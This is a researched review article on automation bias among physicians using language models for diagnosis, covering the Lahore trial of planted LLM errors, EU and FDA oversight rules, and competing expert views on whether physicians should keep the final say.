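# How language models bias physicians' decisions when no one closely supervises the work

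## What the bias is and what supervision means

Physicians increasingly use language models (AI systems that produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT) to help diagnose patients. Physicians who use them tend to move toward the model's answer, including when it is wrong. This is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. Most plans for using these models safely depend on physicians to notice the model's mistakes, so researchers have begun to measure how often physicians notice them and what helps them do so.

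*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case from a trial in Lahore, Pakistan. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system attacks the junction between nerve and muscle. The model suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal degeneration of the nerve cells that control movement. It supported this diagnosis by citing an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in muscle, that nobody had supplied.

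Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, who ran the trial, had deliberately planted the mistake in advice about a vignette, a written case that stands in for a real patient. Physicians who had access to advice containing such errors reasoned less well than colleagues whose advice was sound, though all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI beforehand.

A physician could have caught this error without knowing how language models work. The antibody and eyelid findings were on the screen, and both pointed to myasthenia gravis (ALS usually spares the muscles around the eyes). The electromyogram was missing from the file. A physician who accepted ALS without checking it against those facts would fit the definition of automation bias. AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, adds that people over-rely on automation most under time pressure or a heavy workload. Hospitals often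 bring in AI tools to lighten clinicians' mental load, but clinicians may lighten it by reviewing the output less carefully.

Two other biases could lead to the same wrong diagnosis. Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one has seen or given, and it can happen without a model. A physician who reads "ALS" before forming any view may keep thinking about degenerative nerve disease even after noticing the eyelids, and so may one who thought of ALS unprompted in the first minute. Confirmation bias means favoring information that fits what one already believes. A physician who already suspected ALS would take the model's reply as further evidence for it and, as AHRQ warns, might scrutinize the reply less because it agrees.

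These cases all look alike on an answer sheet, since the physician has written "ALS" in each. A less damning explanation is that the physician simply believed the electromyogram existed. A colleague who reports a test result has usually seen it, and medicine could not function if nobody trusted such reports. A wrong answer after wrong advice is therefore weak evidence of how the physician reasoned, and it takes a more careful comparison to show that it mattered that the advice came from a machine.

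Researchers also divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as in the ALS case. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not mention it. Suppose the model had correctly named myasthenia gravis but left out the chest scan that such patients need to check for a tumor of the thymus gland, which some of them have. A physician who then ordered no scan would have made an error of omission. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease consultation, predicted errors of both kinds. Its example of an error of commission is starting HIV drugs too early, on a model's advice, in a patient with HIV and a cryptococcal infection.

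Experiments that plant errors mostly study commission, because the experimenter has to show the physician something false. Omission is harder to detect, in an experiment or on a ward, because there is no false sentence to disagree with and the physician has to recall the missing item from memory. Omission errors do occur with image-reading AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects diagnosis, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect and also when the AI missed a cancer. AHRQ describes a related habit, automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it is rarely wrong. A better model could make this worse, since physicians would get less practice at finding errors and have less reason to look for them.

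### How a conversational model differs from older decision support

Automation bias long predates ChatGPT. *Black Box Warning* traces the idea to aviation, where autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because crews grew complacent. It also cites a study in which, in a quarter of cases, clinicians accepted an automated electrocardiogram reading that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In another study, false alerts from prescribing software raised the total number of prescribing errors.

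None of those systems could hold a conversation. An electrocardiogram machine prints a label from a short fixed list, and a prescribing alert either appears or doesn't. The physician knows what question the software was answering and can check the answer against the tracing or the drug chart. A language model's answer is open-ended. It can name any disease, rank several, recommend a treatment and include evidence from outside the chart, as the ALS reply did. The physician therefore has more to check and no fixed list of possible errors to look for.

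The answer also comes with well-written reasons. NEJM Clinician, a digest for practicing doctors, introduced the Lahore trial with the phrase "fluency trap", meaning that a plausible-sounding error is harder to catch than a clumsy one. This seems likely, because a physician given only a label has to find the argument for it, while a paragraph of reasoning supplies one. In the ALS case, the fabrication was in the argument. But the trial compared flawed ChatGPT advice with error-free ChatGPT advice. Both groups read fluent text, so the trial shows that bad content misleads, but not how much of the harm came from the fluency.

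A narrow tool also has a track record on its one task. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology*, a review of AI in ear, nose and throat medicine, contrasts systems built and validated for a single diagnostic purpose with language models, whose reliability can vary between clinical contexts. A radiologist can learn what share of cancers a particular mammography program misses and use that to decide how far to trust it. No single number describes the reliability of a model that answers questions about both antibiotics and drooping eyelids.

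What the physician types also shapes the reply. The clearest demonstration in this area involves simulated patients rather than physicians. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 questions from a medical licensing exam dataset, with three repeated runs. The questions were posed as one-off tests, as ordinary multi-turn conversations, and as conversations in which the simulated patient's messages reflected a cognitive bias. Accuracy changed by at most six percentage points for any model between the one-off test and the ordinary conversation. The biased conversations lowered accuracy markedly in all six models.

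Physicians know more than patients and presumably describe cases better, so that drop may not be the same size for them. The mechanism should still apply, because the model has only the conversation to go on. A physician who writes "55-year-old with progressive weakness and dysphagia, ?ALS" has asked a different question from one who lists only the findings. A model may even repeat the physician's own suspicion as though it were an independent analysis, which is called echoing. An electrocardiogram machine cannot do this, because the physician's suspicion is not part of its input.

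### Physician oversight and supervision

When people say that a human "checks" the model, they can mean either physician oversight or supervision. In physician oversight, the treating physician checks the model's output. In supervision, a senior doctor, a second model or the institution checks the physician and the model together.

AHRQ describes a shift toward the first arrangement. Clinicians used to produce a diagnosis or a letter from scratch, and now they increasingly review one that a machine has drafted, acting as the "final filter". AHRQ acknowledges that this assumes people review consistently, and that they do not always do so. The biases described above affect the clinician doing this review. If the model's answer has already pulled the physician toward ALS, the physician's check of that answer is biased from the start, and asking the same physician to look again may not help much.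 A supervisor who has not read the model's reply does not start with that bias.

The most familiar form of supervision is a senior doctor overseeing a trainee in a teaching hospital. Bihorac, who teaches in academic medicine, describes what happens on rounds when a resident proposes ALS. The senior asks which finding suggested it, and then asks, "What do you make of the drooping eyelids?" The question makes the resident reconsider the patient without giving away the answer. It would work as well if the idea had come from a language model, provided the resident had thought about the case enough to answer. A resident who had merely passed on the model's reasoning might recite that reasoning instead, including the electromyogram, and the senior would then need to know the chart well enough to object.

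Some specialties routinely use a second reader, as in Sweden's breast screening program, where two readers normally examine each mammogram. This is expensive, and AI gives institutions a reason to cut it back. The MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, compared standard double reading with AI-supported reading in 105,934 participants. With the AI, an image-reading system rather than a language model, reading workload fell by 44% and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. So less human double-checking need not harm patients, at least on a narrow task where researchers tested the whole arrangement before anyone relied on it. Few clinical uses of language models are both that narrow and tested that way in advance.

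Institutional monitoring catches problems that no individual can see. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when independent researchers tested it. Its area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. Routine use had not exposed the problem. A doctor at the bedside sees one alert at a time and can mistake a false alarm for bad luck, so someone has to count alerts and outcomes over many patients to learn that the tool is poor. Bihorac urges hospitals to do this counting for language models, as they already do for predictive software. This is harder because a free-text answer is not simply right or wrong in the way an alert is.

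Much medical work has none of these checks, so the physician using a model is the only person overseeing it. Fully qualified physicians seeing outpatients make most diagnoses without review by a colleague, as they did before AI. If a physician consults a chatbot between appointments, the record may not show it, so even a later audit might not reveal that the model played a part in the decision.

It is hard to estimate how common that setting has become. NEJM Clinician reports that clinicians increasingly use language models for diagnostic reasoning. In the Lahore trial, where consulting ChatGPT was optional, about 70% of the physicians in both groups did so. They had just finished a course on AI and were working on test cases with the tool at hand, so the figure probably overstates everyday use. Still, it suggests that physicians will use a model if someone gives them one, even when they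 don't have to.

### What the law requires of the human checker

The European Union's AI Act addresses this problem by name. Its provision on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of July 2026) requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias and which is the only cognitive bias it mentions.

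Awareness is a modest requirement, since the article sets no minimum rate of caught errors and does not require anyone to test whether the overseers catch any. The physicians in Lahore had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including how to evaluate its answers, and would presumably have counted as aware. The article requires more for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Such confirmation counts as supervision in the sense used here, but the article has no equivalent requirement for a diagnosis.

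Medical AI falls within the high-risk rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the political agreement of May 2026 on amending the Act settled a long-running doubt by confirming that the rules cover AI-enabled medical devices. The rules do not apply yet, because the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so makers still have no harmonised standard for effective oversight in practice.

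American law comes at the matter from the other side. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is final guidance from the Food and Drug Administration on which software counts as a medical device and so comes under its control. The current version, which the FDA issued on January 29, 2026, replaced one only three weeks old. It is non-binding, but it interprets a statute, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, under which decision support software escapes device regulation if it meets four criteria:

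1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram waveform.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

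Under the fourth criterion, a product can be exempt from agency review if the physician can check the reasons for its recommendations. Physicians who can check the reasons may not do so, and experiments on automation bias largely study this gap. The ALS reply stated its basis openly, so anyone could have looked for the electromyogram and found that there wasn't one.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that the FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to this fourth criterion in the January 6 version of its guidance. The firm also complains that the agency still supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That criticism of the guidance is fair, but it is a weak reason to doubt the bias, since there is newer medical evidence for it. Under the same criterion, the agency will consider how urgent the physician's decision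 is and how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. The attention to urgency matches AHRQ's point about time pressure.

The 2026 guidance is looser in another respect. The 2022 version required software to offer more than one recommendation to avoid regulation. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a tool that turns symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values into a list of possible diagnoses, or into a single one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge whether only one option was appropriate. This matters for anchoring because a list at least reminds the physician that there is a choice to make. A model that wrongly gives ALS as the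 only diagnosis will present it the same way it would present a correct diagnosis of myasthenia gravis.

More rules may follow. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models, and asked for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's basic scheme, which grades a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The American Medical Association (AMA) has also called for oversight in proportion to risk. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best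 equipped to evaluate them.

The European and American rules on medical devices cover products offered for a medical purpose. The model in the Lahore trial was GPT-4o, a general-purpose system that anyone could use. A physician who consults a general chatbot may well be using something that neither set of rules treats as a medical device. In that case, the duty to check its answers comes from the physician's professional obligations and any hospital policy.

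## Four views on whether physicians can check a language model

Researchers disagree about whether physicians can check a language model, and about what checking it well would involve. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues want safeguards in place before models spread through clinics. Laura Zwaan and coauthors want physicians to match their trust in a model to its track record. A group around Eric Horvitz and Jonathan Chen would redesign the software and the order of work. Ezekiel Emanuel and coauthors expect that, for some tasks, patients will soon do better without a physician's check. These groups overlap; Adam Rodman, an internist in Boston, wrote with Zwaan and also coauthored two trials that support the case for redesign.

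### Safeguards before wide use

Qazi and colleagues' Lahore trial tested physician oversight under conditions that favored the physicians. They had been trained in AI, could ignore the model and had conventional references at hand. Physicians who received model advice with planted errors still scored 14 percentage points lower than the rest, according to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

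Qazi and colleagues infer that neither training nor freedom of choice is enough protection. If physicians follow wrong advice just after studying how models fail, untrained physicians in a crowded clinic will probably follow it too. Hospitals therefore need "robust safeguards to ensure human oversight" before they deploy models widely.

Proper checking also takes a lot of work. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, breaks it into three steps. The physician has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, that the model has interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows from all of them together and suits the patient. Anyone can follow a citation, but a physician has to know a trial to notice that the model has applied it to the wrong kind of patient, and the last step comes close to redoing the whole analysis. Ashoo, a physician,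 asks why someone who did all that would use an AI. I would be surprised if most physicians checked more than the citations, and an answer can be wrong even when all its citations are right.

Physicians also have reasons other than bias to defer to a model. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a BMJ article, describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to unnecessary care, but rejecting it requires documentation, reassurance and a justification for skipping the biopsy, and the patient is harmed if the AI was right. The article concludes that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors without giving patients a dependable failsafe.

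As Bihorac notes, the Lahore trial cannot show how much AI training helped, because every participant had it. Ashoo therefore overstates the result in writing that the training made no difference. The trial also had no group working without advice. Half the vignettes in the flawed arm contained errors, and a model that is wrong much less often could leave physicians better off overall even if they never caught a mistake. Qazi and colleagues have shown that a hazard exists, but the case for delaying deployment also depends on how the hazard compares with the benefit.

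### Calibrated trust

In NEJM AI, Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu dispute that such results show that physicians are especially easily misled by machines. They argue that wrong information misleads people regardless of who supplies it. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, it may report a dangerously high potassium level in a healthy patient, and a physician who acts on the report will treat a problem that doesn't exist. Nobody would conclude from this that physicians have a laboratory bias or should stop believing laboratories.

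On this view, the goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a source about as much as its record on that kind of question warrants. Aiming only to avoid the model's errors would be a mistake, because the easiest way to do that is to ignore the model. Two rates help measure calibrated trust. The adoption rate is how often the physician switches to the model's answer when the physician was wrong and the model was right. The resistance rate is how often the physician keeps the right answer when the model was wrong. Someone who always follows the model has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero. A well-calibrated physician does well on both, which requires some sense of when the model is likely to fail.

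How much a physician's judgment can add depends on the task. So Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu sort tasks by the relative accuracy of human and AI, and by whether their errors complement each other, meaning that each tends to be right where the other goes wrong.

A made-up example shows why accuracy alone is not enough. Suppose that a model diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a physician diagnoses 75. They might both be right about 70 patients, with the model alone right about 20, the physician alone right about 5, and neither right about the last 5. Assume that the physician's check changes nothing where both are right or both are wrong. With an adoption rate *a* and a resistance rate *r*, physician and model together then get this many patients right:

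70 + 20*a* + 5*r*

To beat the model's 90, the physician has to correct more of the model's errors than they introduce by rejecting its correct answers. At an adoption rate of 80%, the pair misdiagnoses 4 patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly, so the physician needs a resistance rate above 80% to beat the model. If both accuracies stay the same but the physician is never right when the model is wrong, the pair can at best match the model, however careful the physician is.

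The framework has four zones. In the human-dominant zone, the physician is more accurate and the model has little to add, so the physician should decide. An example would be feeling whether a patient's abdomen is rigid. In the AI-dominant zone, the physician's corrections would mostly introduce errors. Adjusting an insulin dose from home glucose readings may already belong there.

Hybrid review and disagreement resolution make sense for tasks on which the physician and the model make different mistakes. Hybrid review would suit a check for drug interactions. If a patient has twelve medicines on record, the model can compare them all in seconds, and the physician, who knows that the patient stopped taking three of them, can dismiss the irrelevant warnings. Disagreement resolution is better for a puzzling diagnosis. The physician and the model each commit to an answer, and if the answers differ,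 the physician orders another test or calls a specialist.

Placing a task in a zone requires measuring both accuracies and the overlap in errors for that task with the current model. Few hospitals are likely to have those figures, and a new model could move a task to another zone.

Rodman and Zwaan extend this argument in a 2026 editorial in BMJ Quality and Safety. They point out that people usually apply labels of cognitive bias only after a diagnosis has turned out wrong, and that the shortcuts behind the supposed biases also make experts fast. An experienced neurologist may think of myasthenia gravis on seeing drooping eyelids, and nobody calls that anchoring when it is correct. Rodman and Zwaan add that an apparent bias often reflects a gap in knowledge, and that teaching students about biases has done little to reduce errors. They are also wary of vignettes, because their writers often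 try to lure the reader into a predictable mistake. An error under those conditions shows that a bias is possible, but not how common it is on a ward.

The complaint about hindsight is weaker against the Lahore trial. Qazi and colleagues knew which advice was wrong before any physician read it, and they compared randomized groups, so the drop in scores is real regardless of what it is called. The complaint about vignettes does apply, because half the cases in the flawed arm came with deliberately wrong advice.

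In their editorial, Rodman and Zwaan also point out that physicians ask colleagues for second opinions knowing that the colleagues may be wrong, and that a fallible model could help in the same way. They therefore propose testing whether a physician and model together do better than the physician alone, whereas Emanuel and coauthors compare the pair with the model alone. In the made-up example, a pair that gets 86 patients right passes Rodman and Zwaan's test but fails Emanuel's, so the two groups could accept the same data and still give a hospital opposite advice.

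### The order of work and the interface

Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Chen, a physician at Stanford, started from a study they had coauthored. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores on diagnostic cases, although GPT-4 alone scored well above the physicians who used it.

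Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, suspected that the plain chat window was the problem. They built a custom version of GPT-4 by giving it long instructions, without retraining it. The physician and the model each analyze the case. The software then shows the candidate diagnoses in a table, marks who proposed each one, and adds a short critique with the evidence for and against. The physician can then question the model about any of it. In a trial with 70 physicians, those using the system outscored those using conventional resources, whether the physician or the model analyzed the case first.

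Everett and colleagues base their argument for design on a comparison of the two trials, which used the same vignettes and scoring scheme. Physicians without AI scored about the same in each trial, and so did the model alone. Only the physicians with the redesigned system scored higher, so Everett and colleagues credit the tailoring rather than a better model. That is plausible, but nobody randomized physicians between the plain chat window and the custom system. The participants also differed in experience, since 32% of those in the earlier trial were first-time users of generative AI, against 8% in the later one. Even with the redesigned system, physicians did not score higher than the model alone.

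Everett and colleagues see two ways that pairing a physician with a language model can fail. A physician who reads the model's list first may anchor on it. A model that receives the physician's list first may build its answer around that list, even when instructed not to, and so echo the physician instead of giving an independent second opinion.

That effect is much stronger in some models than in others. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published case records to 21 variants of eight models, with and without a clinician's reasoning. An expert's reasoning made every variant more likely to list the correct diagnosis, partly because the expert's list already contained it. Reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 29.8 percentage points but barely changed Gemini 3 Pro's. Telling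 the model that the clinician was uncertain restored lost accuracy in the three models on which the researchers tried it. Software designers can build this signal into a product, which is the kind of remedy this group has in mind.

According to Bihorac, W. Michael Brode recommends in a JAMA Internal Medicine review that clinicians form an assessment before they consult AI, and asks developers to build software that gives them the chance to do so. A physician who has already written down myasthenia gravis can then compare that diagnosis with a model's suggestion of ALS. Building this step into the software matters because a busy physician can easily skip it if it depends on willpower.

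*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026), a newsletter issue for clinicians, describes a paper in the same journal arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of canceling out. A chatbot that echoes a physician's mistaken hunch would have that effect.

Having the physician form an opinion first does not prevent this if the physician's notes go into the chat along with the case, because the model's opinion is then not independent of the physician's. Bihorac would ask anyone selling a diagnostic tool for a stricter demonstration, in which the physician and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's, and the seller shows what happens when they disagree.

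### Leaving some tasks to the model

All of these proposals leave the final answer with a physician. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health policy adviser, questions that arrangement in a JAMA essay of August 2026 with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Its title is "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" Going by Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the argument runs as follows:

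1. Language models already outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together.
3. Models will keep improving, while physicians who rely on them may lose skill.
4. Physicians who can overrule the AI are therefore likely to make its performance on these tasks worse.

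The essay forecasts that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. The table gives one piece of the essay's evidence for each task, drawn from Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

| Task | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Favorable ratings for eliciting complaints in 159 simulated consultations | 97% (Google's AMIE) | 50% |
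| Diagnosing | Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex cases | 60% of 377 cases (ChatGPT o3) | 15.9% of a 302-case subset |
| Choosing tests | Correct diagnosis in 56 difficult cases | About four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost (Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) | Worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet |
| Recommending treatment | Appropriate treatment in 159 simulated consultations | 90% (AMIE) | 37% |
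| Managing chronic disease | Median time to the best insulin dose in type 2 diabetes | 15 days (voice-based AI) | More than 56 days |

These gaps are large, but some of the comparisons favor the AI by leaving out the colleagues and internet access that physicians normally have. Only the insulin trial involved treating actual patients, and the essay's evidence on chronic disease covers four conditions: diabetes, osteoarthritis, breast cancer and high blood lipids.

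The claim about humans and AI together matters most, because a model could outperform physicians and still gain from their corrections. Emanuel and coauthors base it mainly on a meta-analysis of 106 human-AI experiments, which found that adding a human lowered performance when the AI was better than the human. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, notes that such results contradict a basic expectation of medical informatics, that humans and computers work best together. It adds that the studies do not capture the breadth of clinical practice.

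Emanuel and coauthors offer two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, which researchers have documented among endoscopists who use AI-assisted colonoscopy.

Algorithm aversion is close to the opposite of automation bias. Qazi and colleagues worry that physicians accept bad advice, while Emanuel and coauthors worry that they refuse good advice. The same physician can do both, and would then have a low resistance rate for bad advice and a low adoption rate for good advice.

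They cite chess as a precedent. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and for years afterward a human with a computer could still beat a computer alone. By 2017 the best programs had overtaken those teams. But a chess program has complete information about the board, whereas a medical model has only the information that someone has collected and entered. A physician who notices that the patient is short of breath walking in from the waiting room may have information that the model lacks.

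Two of the four authors stand to profit if regulators and insurers accept care without a physician. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures. Their interest is a reason to look closely at which studies the authors counted, though it does not make the argument wrong. According to epocrates, a meta-analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI, but the authors dismissed it because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Much of their own evidence also comes from models that newer ones have replaced. The newer models are presumably better at the tasks, which helps the claim about AI alone. Their effect on the claim about physicians working with AI is less clear, since physicians might also work better with a better model.

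The authors concede that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and that liability, regulation and payment rules limit how far anyone can test AI alone on real patients. They also acknowledge that a few studies since 2024 still found physicians equal or superior, for instance at diagnosing intermittent atrial fibrillation and cases with atypical features, and that models can behave unpredictably when testers deliberately try to make them fail. Surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures still need people. The authors exempt radiology too, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there and the two work best together. They write that the prospect is "unsettling but seems probable".

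The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that "simply performing a diagnostic test" does not amount to practicing medicine. He may be right, but his point does not address the claim about accuracy on the five tasks. The physician Sumant Ranji raises a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that doing better on measurable steps of care often fails to improve patients' outcomes, and cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans without reducing treatment failures. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept AI's growing role only delays decisions about how to use it and pay for it.

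### Questions that evidence could answer

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much it matters that a person is answerable for a diagnosis. The rest turns on questions that experiments could settle:

1. Does the same wrong advice mislead physicians more when they think it comes from a language model than when they think it comes from a colleague or a textbook? If not, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right that there is nothing special about the machine.
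2. On tasks where the model is more accurate than the physician, does letting the physician overrule it raise or lower the number of correct answers? Emanuel and coauthors predict a fall. A fair test would use a current model and let physicians consult their usual references.
3. Do physicians and current models go wrong on the same patients? The more their errors overlap, the less any form of physician oversight can add to a strong model.
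4. Do trained or experienced physicians catch more of a model's errors than otherwise similar colleagues? Qazi and colleagues showed that training is not sufficient, which leaves open whether it helps.
5. With the same physicians and the same model, how far do adoption and resistance rates move when the software asks for the physician's answer first, or keeps that answer from the model? Large changes would bear out Horvitz, Chen and Brode.
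6. Do patients fare better when a physician has the final say, when the model does, or when someone else checks them both? Scores on vignettes cannot answer this, and it is the comparison a hospital most needs.

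## Is it automation bias or the ordinary effect of wrong information?

A physician who follows wrong advice may have trusted a machine too much or relied sensibly on a source that is usually right. Suppose a patient must have either myasthenia gravis or ALS, and a physician considers myasthenia 70% likely. An adviser who is right nine times out of ten then says ALS. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability of ALS rises from 30% to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 79%. The physician should therefore switch to ALS, whether the adviser is a chatbot or a neurologist. Only a physician who was more than 90% sure of myasthenia should stay with it.

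Physicians who take advice from any source will make some mistakes because the advice is wrong. An experiment demonstrates bias only if it finds that physicians defer even when the evidence in front of them should outweigh the advice, or that they defer more to a machine than to an equally reliable person. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu doubt that physicians defer more to machines. Experiments that vary only the stated source of the advice mostly support them, but those experiments are small and none used a language model.

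### The Lahore trial

The trial by Qazi and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2026) most closely resembles how a physician would consult a chatbot. Between June 20 and August 15, 2025, 44 physicians from several Pakistani institutions worked through six vignettes in 75 minutes, in person or by video. Twenty-two of them, chosen at random, could consult unmodified advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers treated as error-free. The other 22 could consult advice with planted errors in three of the six cases. The cases came in random order so that nobody could spot a pattern.

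The trial's registry record, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. This matters for the Bayesian argument because, if the case notes contained enough to expose each error, a careful reader should have been well above 90% sure of the right answer, and following the advice was a failure to check.

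For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, named the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the results:

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
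| Top diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The adjustment presumably corrects for chance differences between two small groups. It makes both gaps noticeably larger, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives 95% confidence intervals of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the reasoning score and 10.0 to 26.6 for the top diagnosis. The journal version reports the same estimates but different intervals.

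The two outcomes also overlap, because a physician who named the wrong disease lost much of the reasoning score too. Under the rubric in the registry record, the best top diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9, while each plausible diagnosis on the list, each correct finding and each correct next step earned only 1. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), planned to award only 2 points for the best top diagnosis. Flawed advice would probably have lowered the score under either scheme, since it clearly lowered the number of correct diagnoses, but the size of the drop depends on the weights.

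The same registration gives a planned size of 25 physicians per group, which was calculated to be enough to detect a difference of 8 points. The actual trial was slightly smaller but found a difference of more than 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. It is harder to decide what to compare the result with.

### What the trial did not compare

Every group received advice, so the gap is between physicians given partly wrong advice and those given correct advice. Some summaries wrongly imply that one group worked without AI. The newsletter AI-Rx, for example, described the gap as a "14-percentage-point reduction from AI exposure" and wrote of lower accuracy "in the AI-assisted group".

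The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to allow these tools. The trial's results are compatible with the same physicians scoring either 80% or 70% unaided. If they would have scored 80%, the flawed advice lowered their scores by about 7 points and the good advice raised them by about 5. If they would have scored 70%, even advice that was wrong half the time left them slightly better off.

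The effect of the AI course is also unknown, since everyone took it. A follow-up trial of warning signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again enrolled only AI-trained physicians, so it can't measure that effect either.

### How much harm each wrong answer does

A hospital's model would presumably be wrong much less than half the time, and a rough calculation adjusts for this. Suppose that the group with flawed advice lost nothing on the three cases where its advice was sound. The average loss of 14.0 points over six cases then came entirely from the other three, so each wrong answer cost

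14.0 ÷ 0.5 = 28 points

on the case concerned. For a model that errs in a share *e* of cases, the average loss would be 28*e*. That is 2.8 points at an error rate of 10%, and about 0.6 points at 2%. Starting from the raw gap of 11.6 points instead gives 23 points per wrong answer and 2.3 points at a 10% error rate.

The spread of the scores is some evidence that the loss was concentrated in certain cases. The standard deviation was 30.5 points in the flawed group and 19.7 in the other. Large drops on a few cases would widen the spread more than a small, even decline across all six, which would leave it about the same.

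Still, the flawed group may have done worse on the sound cases too. A physician who caught one planted error might have stopped trusting the model and rejected good advice later, in which case 28 points is too high. Catching an error could also have made physicians more watchful for the next one, in which case 28 points is too low for ordinary use, where errors are rare and nothing prompts physicians to look for them. The calculation assumes that the harm per error is the same at every error rate, but automation complacency is a reason to expect more harm per error as errors become rarer.

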